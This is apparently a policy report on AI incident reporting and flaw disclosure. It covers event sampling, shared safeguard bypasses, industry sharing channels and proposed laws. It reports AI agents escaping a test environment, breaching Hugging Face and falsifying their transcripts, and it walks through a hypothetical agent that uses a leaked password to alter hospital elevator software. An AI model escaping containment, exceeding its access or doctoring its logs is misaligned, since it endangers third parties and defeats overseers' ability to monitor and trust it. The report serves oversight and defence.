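| Several safeguards remain when the agent is stopped | 39,580 | Four quarterly summaries, plus the records of 400 events chosen at random | 4 summaries × 25 hours + 400 records × 0.5 hours = 300 hours |

The total is 1,300 hours, which is less than a year's work for one official. Reading all 40,000 records at half an hour each would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for 11 officials.

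Most of the reduction in the regulator's workload comes from grouping and sampling. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. To limit its workload, the regulator could reasonably treat 50 escapes through the same badly configured server as one case, as long as the report gives the number of escapes. EU rules already require banks and other financial companies to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause.

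The sample lets officials check whether the developer is sorting events honestly and competently. If 1% of the events in the lowest tier belonged in a higher one, a random sample of 400 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10 of the 39,580 were in the wrong tier, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling can therefore expose careless sorting, but it will usually miss a single disaster hidden in the lowest tier. Officials or an independent auditor should choose the sample, because a developer could choose 400 harmless events.

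The summaries are useful mainly for spotting changes. Gomez and colleagues recommend a method from finance, where companies expect some losses from fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. The method also suits ongoing harms. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the existence of such users required an urgent report, companies would have to file one every week, so a sudden rise would be a better trigger.

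Each summary must include the amount of use as well as the number of events. Suppose blocked escapes rise from 10,000 in one quarter to 25,000 in the next, while test runs rise from one million to five million. The rate halves, from 1% to 0.5%, even though the count more than doubles.

### The objection that regulators will drown

Critics of broad triggers can argue that officials will miss the few reports that matter. Ortega wants a narrow definition partly to keep false alarms from slowing the government down. Agencies that handle cyberattacks already have trouble deciding which reports to read first. CISA changed its reporting form in November 2026 partly to help analysts prioritise, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). A company could also exploit a broad rule by burying one embarrassing report among thousands of trivial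 ones.

This is a strong objection to requiring an urgent, separate report on every event, but a weak one to requiring counts and samples. The developer has to sort its events anyway, and the government mostly needs to check that the developer sorts them well. Officials can also narrow the triggers later, once they have some evidence. Hoefer argues that a large collection of reports would show which events look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. If officials start with a narrow rule, they won't collect the evidence needed to learn what it leaves out.

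Neither the tiers nor the random sample can include an event that nobody detects, such as an escape that a monitor misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Johnson reports that the federal guidance warns developers not to rely on AI monitors alone. A developer with poor monitoring could send the government the most reassuring summary, so officials would also need to know how the company looks for incidents and how often it tests its monitors.

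## How could AI developers warn one another about flaws they share?

AI developers can use coordinated disclosure for ordinary bugs in their products, but it works less well for weaknesses in the models themselves. If several companies' models have the same weakness, someone also has to tell each company. The largest American developers have exchanged such warnings privately since 2025, although outsiders can't tell how much this has improved safety.

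### Does coordinated disclosure work for AI flaws?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that people can identify a defect, that its owner can fix it, that someone can test the fix, and that publication eventually becomes safe. These assumptions hold for some AI flaws and not others:

| | Software bug | Shared bypass | Learned tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An office assistant's website lets one customer open another's files | One way of wording requests gets several companies' chatbots to ignore their safeguards | A medical chatbot tends to give children adult doses |
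| Can people identify the defect? | Yes, in the code | They can describe the method, but not the fault inside each model | Only as a pattern across many answers |
| Can an owner fix it? | Yes | Each developer can change only its own model | The model's developer may be able to, but a clinic that uses it can only work around it |
| Can someone test the fix? | Yes | Against the known method, but not every variation | Only statistically |
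| When is publication safe? | Once the fix is in place | Perhaps never, if one model remains exposed | Usually at once, because users can protect themselves |

The bug can be easier to fix than one in the elevator software, because if the assistant runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can fix it for every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. But *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that outsiders often can't see which version they are using or reproduce the problem after a fix. That makes it hard for the finder to check the fix.

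Developers cannot fix the shared bypass by correcting a faulty line of code. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, explain that removing such a weakness may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at ordinary tasks, or be impossible. A developer may therefore leave the weakness in the model and add a filter that recognises the known method.

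Testing is also harder when a model fails only occasionally. Suppose a bypass works once in 50 attempts on average, and after a fix, a tester tries it 50 times without success. There would be a 36% chance of that result even if the fix did nothing. It takes about 150 failed attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

The bigger difficulty is choosing a publication date. Suppose five developers have the same weakness, and each has an 80% chance of blocking the bypass within 90 days. If those chances are independent, all five will succeed only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Publishing on day 90 will therefore probably expose at least one company's users, but waiting for the slowest developer removes its reason to hurry. One compromise is to publish which models are affected and give the working method only to their developers. Customers can then choose a safer model, and attackers learn less.

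### Models that nobody can recall

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so they can't recall a flawed model. An elevator vendor can't recall its old software either, but most building managers will want the corrected version. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

When a model runs on other people's computers, its developer may never hear about an incident. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore want incident reporting to span the supply chain, including companies that build products on a model. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

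An embargo is less useful for a flaw in an open-weight model, because many copies will never get the fix. An early warning would help more if it went to the companies running the model, because they can filter its inputs and outputs. Sites such as Hugging Face could also put a notice on the model's download page.

### Two proposals for disclosing AI flaws

Someone who finds a mistake in an AI model needs a way to show that it is a flaw, because some mistakes are expected. A spam filter that misses one email is working normally, as Cattell and colleagues note, but an easy way to get past the filter should be reported. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer would state both in an extended *model card*, a public document that describes the model.

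The finder would send the developer examples of the behaviour and explain how they contradict the card. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine data the developer considers too sensitive to show the finder. Software would keep rerunning the examples from accepted reports, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next.

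Suppose that, according to the medical chatbot's card, no more than one dose in 1,000 will be wrong, and a finder submits five wrong doses. If the finder asked 100 questions, the claim on the card is almost certainly false. If the finder asked 10,000, about ten errors would be consistent with the card, so five are no evidence of a flaw. The panel therefore has to know how the finder chose the examples.

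A developer could avoid most reports by promising very little on its model card, and Ortega's national security cases have the same weakness. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause. Once enough people used a model for some purpose, that purpose would fall within the model's scope even if the developer had never mentioned it.

The second proposal concerns where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three let the finder stay anonymous. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a bypass that works on several companies' models must therefore report it to each company separately, often on a different form.

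The proposed alternative, FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required fields. The person who found the flaw first states whether it has caused harm and whether someone could exploit it, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. The finder also chooses which developers, agencies and databases receive the report. By default the system stores no copy, so it does not build up a collection of unfixed flaws that thieves could steal.

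OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped shape the form's design, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form mainly helps people who find flaws in other organizations' models. A developer that discovers a flaw in its own model could use it to warn rivals, but would still need a reason to do so.

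### What developers accept

A developer may also refuse to treat a report as a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, using data up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The policies that named particular kinds of AI flaw treated them very differently:

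| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by studying its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Planted instructions that the model obeys | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Bypassing safeguards | 3 | 8 |
| False statements | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security holes. Google said it excluded bypasses because they affect only the user's own session and preventing them completely may be infeasible. Those are fair reasons not to pay a reward for every bypass, but the information is still worth having, because a user who learns how to make a weapon can harm people outside that session.

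Some companies take these reports through a separate channel. Google has one for abuse of its products, and Piao and colleagues quote a reward programme focused on "universal jailbreaks", which bypass a model's safeguards in general. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised finders some legal protection, compared with 18% of the others. But most public AI incidents linked to these companies concerned harmful content, which the policies often exclude.

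### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

Developers also find flaws themselves. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about such flaws, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In May 2026, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

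The channel covers three kinds of information:

- flaws, including bypasses and ways to corrupt training data;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model;
- dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act autonomously.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as testing their models or improving their safeguards. A company that learned about a dangerous new capability in a rival's model could test its own model for it, but not use the information to build a better product.

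The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update, says members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of bypasses. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief adds that this sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document says how many warnings members shared, who sent them or which safeguards changed. Both predate the summer's agent breakouts, so they can't show whether other developers would have learned of those sooner through the Forum's channel than they did from the news.

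The channel is best known for its use against a commercial threat. According to a marketing article titled *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models. Sharing was unusually easy to justify because each company stood to lose business to the copies, whereas a company has less to gain from admitting that its own agent escaped.

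The channel also leaves out important developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies. The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members. It argues that companies should generally report near misses through voluntary channels, because broad reporting laws could discourage them from sharing. That argument would be more convincing if the Forum published enough figures for outsiders to judge whether its channel works.

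### A sharing centre for AI

A dedicated centre could reach companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, similar to those that banks and hospitals already have. A year later, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues still listed such a centre as a proposal in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). They credit the Forum with some coordination but see gaps in its membership, its depth on security and its arrangements for day-to-day sharing.

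Their paper also ranks what experts think the field should do first. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored the options at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. Information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. It came sixth in cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for how hard the work is and how much of it others are already doing. The ranking is a small group's judgement about priorities and doesn't show that sharing works.

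Gekker and colleagues want the centre to favour speed over completeness, because models change so quickly that a warning may be useless within months. The centre would also need strong security. They also suggest removing names from reports, charging membership fees and making some benefits conditional on reporting incidents. Conditional benefits could reduce the problem that CISA's automated exchange had, where many participants received information but few contributed it.

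Several governments are interested in more sharing. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would exchange information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The following month, CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) described a report that urged the government to make that designation and name CISA as the lead agency, which would give a sharing centre an obvious federal partner.

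Sharing within one country would still leave out many developers. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He argued that the lessons of serious incidents should not stay within one company or country.

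### Public databases

Anyone can already learn from public records of AI failures. The AI Incident Database had collected 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Anyone can submit a report, and people review each one. Another project, the AI Vulnerability Database, assesses open-source models.

These databases can show which kinds of harm recur, but they are a poor way to send an urgent warning. The AI Incident Database collects news stories, so it misses failures that no journalist hears about, including most of those in a developer's test environment. A news story about the medical chatbot might describe a child's overdose without explaining why the model chose the dose. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither database has a process for warning a developer privately before publication or for letting it dispute an entry.

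McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own databases and connect them. Eight years later, McGregor writes that this has not happened in the way the project intended, largely because a written record of harm can help someone sue. Governments could do part of this work by recording failures in the AI systems they use. They have reasons to want those systems to work, and they would not have to wait for developers to volunteer information.

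### Could AI developers create their own INPO?

AI has nothing like INPO, the nuclear operators' private safety body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch an AI safety standards body by early 2027. To resemble INPO, it would have to inspect and grade its members as well as write standards.

Six conditions helped INPO succeed, and frontier AI meets them unevenly:

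| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Shared fate | Partly. A disaster at one developer could bring restrictions on all of them, but rivals could also win its customers |
| Few members | Mostly. Few companies train the most capable models, but some are in China, and others release open weights |
| Comparable designs | Partly. The same bypass can work on several companies' models, but developers keep their training methods secret |
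| Insurance | No. Developers have no jointly owned insurer that requires membership |
| A strong regulator | Not yet. American developers don't need a licence to run a model |
| Little competition on safety | No. A developer can use a better safety record to attract customers |

The White House has already treated developers as a group by demanding disclosure from all of them after Anthropic's visa incident. But competition weakens the incentive to help a rival. In the earlier example of shared fate, publishing a warning cost a company 3 units, so the company gained if the warning cut the chance of a 100-unit loss by more than 3 percentage points. If the company would also win 40 units of business from the rival that had the accident, its net loss would be only 60 units, and the warning would have to cut the chance by more than 5 points.

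Inspections would be even harder to arrange. Nuclear operators mostly don't compete, so they can lend INPO their engineers, but an engineer on loan from OpenAI would learn valuable secrets while inspecting Anthropic. The new body could hire permanent inspectors instead, but they might soon fall behind the technology.

The lack of a strong regulator may matter most. Peach Bottom's managers resisted INPO's criticism for years, until the NRC shut the plant. An AI body could expel a developer that ignored its advice, but the developer would lose little without a licence or insurance at stake. Fines under the state laws are small for companies of this size. The EU can impose much larger ones, so the body would have more influence if European regulators took its findings seriously.

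Developers could still copy the parts of INPO that expose the fewest secrets. A similar body could collect accounts of escapes and bypasses, tell every member what to check, and have independent auditors confirm that members did so. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face became known, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. A recommendation from such a body to look for escapes might have prompted those searches earlier.

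### Would sharing break antitrust law?

A purely technical warning carries little antitrust risk. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 probably doesn't protect a warning that a model gives wrong doses for children, but even that warning would be hard to portray as an attempt to raise prices.

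The Forum's limits on sharing and using information also help members stay within the law. Gekker and colleagues recommend clearly separating security work from commercial coordination. To do this, a developer could send its warning to the Forum's staff, who would remove commercial details before passing it on. Each recipient would then decide separately what to do.

Agreeing to act together is riskier than sharing a warning. If five developers promised not to release new models until all of them had blocked a way around their safeguards, customers would temporarily lose the benefits of competition, even if the delay made them safer. Congress could permit time-limited agreements of this kind for severe dangers, with a government official present.

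A standards body could also harm competition by excluding smaller companies. Suppose it required $50 million of testing before each release. Google could easily pay, but a start-up might have to leave the market, even if its model was much less dangerous. Basing requirements on a model's capabilities would reduce this problem, as would giving smaller developers a vote. The three companies plan to run their body without government oversight, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a costly requirement is meant to improve safety or keep rivals out.

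## How should governments write AI incident-reporting rules?

Governments want AI incident reports both to hold companies accountable and to prevent future failures. The easiest way to serve both aims is to set up two channels, a compulsory one for reporting serious events and a protected one for sharing lessons. Wei and Heim compared nine industries, found few systems that serve both aims, and suggest that a government may need a separate system for each.

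They also broke the design of a reporting system into seven choices, which three American systems have made differently:

| Choice | Nuclear: the NRC | Cyber: CIRCIA, once in force | AI: California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Learning and accountability | Mainly warning others | Mainly oversight |
| Who reports, and to whom | Plant operators, to their regulator | Victims of attacks, to CISA | Developers and the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
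| Type of incident | Mainly safety | Security | Safety and security |
| How far the danger must go | A badly degraded barrier is enough | A substantial attack or a ransom payment | Usually injury or enormous damage |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Is the reporter's name public? | Yes | No | No |
| What happens next | Inspections, possible fines, publication | Anonymised warnings, quarterly findings | An annual anonymised summary |

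Wei and Heim also count violations of people's rights as incidents. The EU's AI Act covers them, but none of these three systems does.

The choices depend on one another. Voluntary reporting, for example, rarely suits an agency that issues fines.

### Mandatory, voluntary or both

A voluntary system works only if companies join it. The Federal Railroad Administration copied NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation and had NASA run the railway version. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think AI developers could be just as hard to recruit. Mandatory reporting produces more reports, at least in medicine. One analysis estimated that medical device manufacturers, which were legally required to report, filed 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database.

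A legal duty to report covers only the events that lawmakers thought of and that companies know about. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. It warns that voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. To address this, it proposes a common set of required facts, with additions for each sector.

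People rarely tell the government when a product fails. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem reported it to the shop or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. A public hotline for AI incidents would miss most complaints unless the law also made companies pass on the serious ones.

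Employees may know more than any customer, but they risk their jobs by reporting. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this protection as a difference from New York's law.

The Frontier Model Forum would leave near-miss reporting voluntary, while GovAI would make it mandatory. A reasonable compromise is to require reports on a short list of control failures and protect voluntary reports on everything else.

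### A regulator or a separate body

In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub at NIST, which works closely with companies but doesn't punish them. They also considered CISA but doubted that it had the expertise to deal with biological weapons or discrimination by algorithms. They estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Companies that let the hub share an anonymous version of their reports could see more of what others had sent.

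Another reason for a separate body is that regulators may not want reports that make them look bad, as Wei and Heim point out. But a body without legal powers can't force a company to fix anything. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years, but it took the NRC to close it. Serious incidents should therefore go to a regulator, and technical lessons to a body like NIST.

Both recipients would need staff who can act on the reports. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that requiring reports does not create the capacity to respond to them. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the House of Representatives received in July 2026, had this problem. It would have sent reports to a new Commerce Department official, whom *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a Canary Institute blog post, described as "an at-will appointee with no budget".

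### A quick notice, then a full report

The Forum also warns against hasty deadlines. If a company must report the root cause before finding it, it will either send an unreliable report or struggle to send one at all. This is a good reason not to require an explanation within 72 hours, but it hardly applies to a notice that an incident has occurred.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest that a company busy containing an incident could send a simple notice first and a thorough report later. They also object to laws that require a report only if the event shows increased catastrophic risk. Often nobody can judge that without an investigation, which the report is meant to start.

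Nuclear and cyber rules already separate the notice from the explanation, but American AI laws mostly don't:

| Rule | First notice | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: NRC | 1, 4 or 8 hours, by phone | Within 60 days |
| Cyber: CIRCIA, not yet in force | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Updates until the incident is over |
| Cyber: EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report 14 days after a fix is available, or about a month after the 72-hour notice for a severe incident |
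| AI: California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours in an emergency | Optional |
| AI: New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours in an emergency | Optional |
| AI: EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| AI: FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 72 hours | Left to later regulations |

California gives developers the most time to report an incident and doesn't require them to explain it afterwards. New York's 72-hour deadline allows enough time for a notice, but a company could send a vague one and report nothing more. A legislature could require a notice within 72 hours, as New York does, and a full account within 60 days, as the NRC does.

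### Keeping the evidence

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that American state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep or what investigation must follow. Illinois will require an annual independent audit, but an auditor can't examine logs that the company has deleted.

Arnold and Llerena listed questions that OpenAI's first description of the Hugging Face breach left open. They asked how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the task put strong pressure on the agents to cheat, how the agents' safeguards differed from those on public models, and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. To answer such questions, investigators need the agents' instructions, a record of their actions, the exact model versions, the test environment's settings and any alerts from the monitors.

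Some of the agents in the breach falsified their transcripts, according to Bastians and Herbosch, so developers should keep a copy of the logs where the agents can't change it. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) wants the law to make companies preserve logs from internal tests instead of resetting them.

It is unclear how long AI companies should keep records. CISA's proposed cyber rule would require two years, while the Institute for Law and AI suggests five in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026). Logs from a public chatbot may contain private conversations, so the longer period should apply only to records connected with an incident.

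### Independent investigation

Carson notes that METR investigated the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's permission, on OpenAI's schedule and within OpenAI's limits. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. This access would help, but a company could withdraw it just when an investigation became embarrassing.

Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate the most significant AI incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is the obvious model. It can compel testimony and documents but cannot fine anyone. Companies take part in its investigations, which gives them early access to the facts, and plaintiffs cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Congress created the board by statute, so a president can't abolish it as easily as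 the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

California could instead have the office that receives incident reports investigate them. The Institute for Law and AI proposes letting that office demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings. This would be quicker to set up than a new agency, but the office might have to investigate its own mistakes, as the NRC would have had to after Three Mile Island if there had been no Kemeny Commission.

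### Fixes, silence and false reports

An investigation makes AI safer only if someone acts on it. The NRC kept Davis-Besse shut for two years after workers found the hole in its reactor lid, and let it restart in March 2004. The federal AI guidance advises developers to strengthen their controls before a system resumes operation, according to Hoefer, but doesn't require them to. A law could bar a developer from repeating the test until it had shown a regulator that the problem was fixed. The pause would slow the developer relative to its rivals and give it a reason to hide incidents, so the rule should cover only serious ones.

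Other developers also need to learn from a reported incident. The Institute for Law and AI proposes letting California send confidential alerts to companies with the same vulnerability, which SB 53 doesn't allow. A regulator could also require each recipient to reply by a set date, saying whether it has fixed the problem, is unaffected, or needs more time. INPO's experience suggests that someone should then check some of the replies.

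A flat fine gives a company little reason to report an incident once the deadline has passed. A daily fine increases the penalty the longer the company waits. At $1 million a day, a company that waited a month would owe about $30 million. Penalties also need a clear definition of what companies must report. When American rules on car defects were vague, manufacturers told investigators that no defects existed, and one later recalled cars for the problem investigators had identified.

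Heavy fines for failing to report incidents could discourage a company from looking for them. The Institute for Law and AI therefore proposes requiring companies to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents.

The law should punish lies but not honest mistakes. A developer that reports 72 hours after an incident will get some facts wrong, and it should be able to correct them without being fined. Knowingly misleading a federal agency is already a crime. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million after admitting that employees had misled the NRC about the Davis-Besse plant before workers found a hole in the reactor's lid. Juries later convicted two of its former engineers.

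### Testing GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends seven changes to state and European rules. Nuclear and cyber experience supports most of them:

| Recommendation | Nuclear or cyber experience | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The NRC learns from failed equipment that hurt nobody | Strong, if officials can limit the volume |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test | Strong |
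| Require independent investigations of serious events | Outside reviews found causes that Babcock & Wilcox and Microsoft had not made public | Strong |
| Make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible | Everyone knows who owns a reactor, but hackers often hide who they are | Weak |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators of cyberattacks depend on logs, which many victims don't keep | Strong |
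| Pilot a safe harbor for candid, early reports | Aviation has had one for decades, but the NRC gets detailed reports without one | Mixed |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | INPO sends inspectors to see whether plants have acted | Strong |

Tracing agents is the hardest of these to copy from nuclear or cybersecurity reporting, but it is needed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the public learned only five days later that the agents were OpenAI's. Developers could give each test agent an identifier that a victim could look up to find an emergency phone number. An escaped agent might remove its identifier, so the developer would also need network records to confirm where the agent had been.

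Requiring developers to report failures in internal tests is more contentious, because tests are supposed to produce failures. But with an exemption for planned tests like the NRC's, developers would only have to report unplanned failures.

### Open models, deployed agents and victims

SB 53 covers only incidents involving a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds cannot account for AI agents, whose risk depends on how independently they act, which tools they have and where people use them. By early 2026, people had released and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

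The threshold may also miss the largest companies' own systems. The Institute for Law and AI notes that public data doesn't confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above the threshold. The institute would require frontier developers to report qualifying incidents involving any of their foundation models, regardless of the model's size.

That would not cover a small business whose agent runs on a downloaded model. The cyber law CIRCIA will require a large hospital to report an attack regardless of who wrote its software. An AI law could similarly require whoever operates an agent to report a break-in or serious injury. Requiring the same business to report every near miss would cost far more, and regulators would probably learn less from it.

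The people an AI agent harms may have no connection to its developer or operator. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the federal guidance leaves them exposed. The guidance tells developers to coordinate with affected parties, but developers can ignore it. In a nuclear emergency, the plant alerts state and local agencies before it calls the NRC. An AI law could similarly require that victims be told before the regulator.

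### The bills in Congress

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress should create a reporting system. Thallam attributes the summer's incidents to companies building faulty test environments, rather than to models outsmarting them, and says that cybersecurity standards that are years old could have prevented the failures. If so, reports would be especially useful, because every developer could check its own test environment for the same mistake. This diagnosis does not fully fit the Hugging Face breach, since Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, which ordinary precautions might have contained but could not have patched.

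Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted that breach. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the original bill would have required reports of deception, loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. But a report would have had to state only the date, why the event qualified and whether it involved internal use. Officials could not have demanded more information, and the bill would have replaced the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. Another House bill, from June, would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

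*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI as of December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest, by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws.

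None is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

### Overlapping duties

If Congress adds a federal duty and leaves the state laws in place, a company could have to report one escaped agent to the Commerce Department, three states and the EU's AI Office. California's law offers a partial solution. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to the state's or stricter, even if it doesn't require a report to California, according to the statute text on Counsel Stack. New York's law has a similar provision. If both states used these provisions, a company could satisfy both by following one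 federal rule.

The states would then depend on the federal government to collect the reports and pass them on. Congress could reduce that risk by copying the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes a single report of an oil spill or railway accident and sends it to every agency that needs it.

A developer would still have to file separately in Europe. But the AI Act lets European regulators share information with foreign governments under confidentiality agreements, as Bastians and Herbosch point out, so American officials could at least compare the two accounts.

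### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a developer tests an agent overnight by asking it to repair a practice copy of elevator software. The practice copy crashes. A misconfigured server, meant only to supply the agent with programming tools, also lets it reach the internet. At 1 a.m. the agent finds the elevator vendor's real system, logs in with a password that an employee had posted online, and installs its repair. Six elevators in a large hospital stop for 40 minutes. Nobody is hurt. At 9 a.m. an engineer reads a monitoring alert and works out what happened.

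The developer would probably not have to report this under SB 53. Under a two-channel law, it would report the event to a regulator and send the technical lesson to a separate learning centre. The centre could not fine anyone or give the developer's analysis to the regulator. The 9 a.m. discovery is hour 0:

| Hour | Victims, regulator and public | Learning centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer stops every agent that uses the server and locks the logs | |
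| 1 | The developer phones the elevator vendor, which blocks the password, removes the repair and calls the hospital | |
| 4 | The developer sends the regulator a one-page notice: what happened, whether any agent is still loose, and what it doesn't know yet. The regulator copies it to the states | |
| 10 | | The developer explains how the server let the agent out |
| 16 | | The centre reproduces the problem and tells other developers which setting to check, without mentioning elevators |
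| 30 | | A second developer finds the same mistake. Its agents had reached the internet twice but touched nothing, and it reports a near miss |
| 48 | The developer announces that it has paused the tests, who is reviewing them and when it will give an update | The centre reminds developers that have not replied |
| 72 | The developer sends a fuller account and corrects an error: eight elevators stopped, not six. The hospital files its own report with CISA under the same incident number | |

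The public announcement follows *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, which recommends that any details useful for repeating an attack go only to people who need them to evaluate or fix the problem.

On the fifth day, independent investigators take the case because the agent disrupted a hospital. They copy the logs and interview the engineers. The developer must submit its full report by day 60 and can't resume this kind of test until the regulator has checked the server. If the regulator decides to fine the developer, it can use the logs and the notices but not the analysis that went to the learning centre.

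The second developer benefits most from the protected channel. Its agents harmed nobody, so it had no victim to notify and might never have looked at the server without the alert. The first developer gets less protection because its rivals can guess who sent the lesson once they read the public announcement, although by then the rivals have had 32 hours to check their own servers.

The scheme would not have shortened the eight-hour delay between the agent's escape and the engineer's discovery of it. That would have required either a monitor that could stop the agent by itself or a person awake to read the alert.
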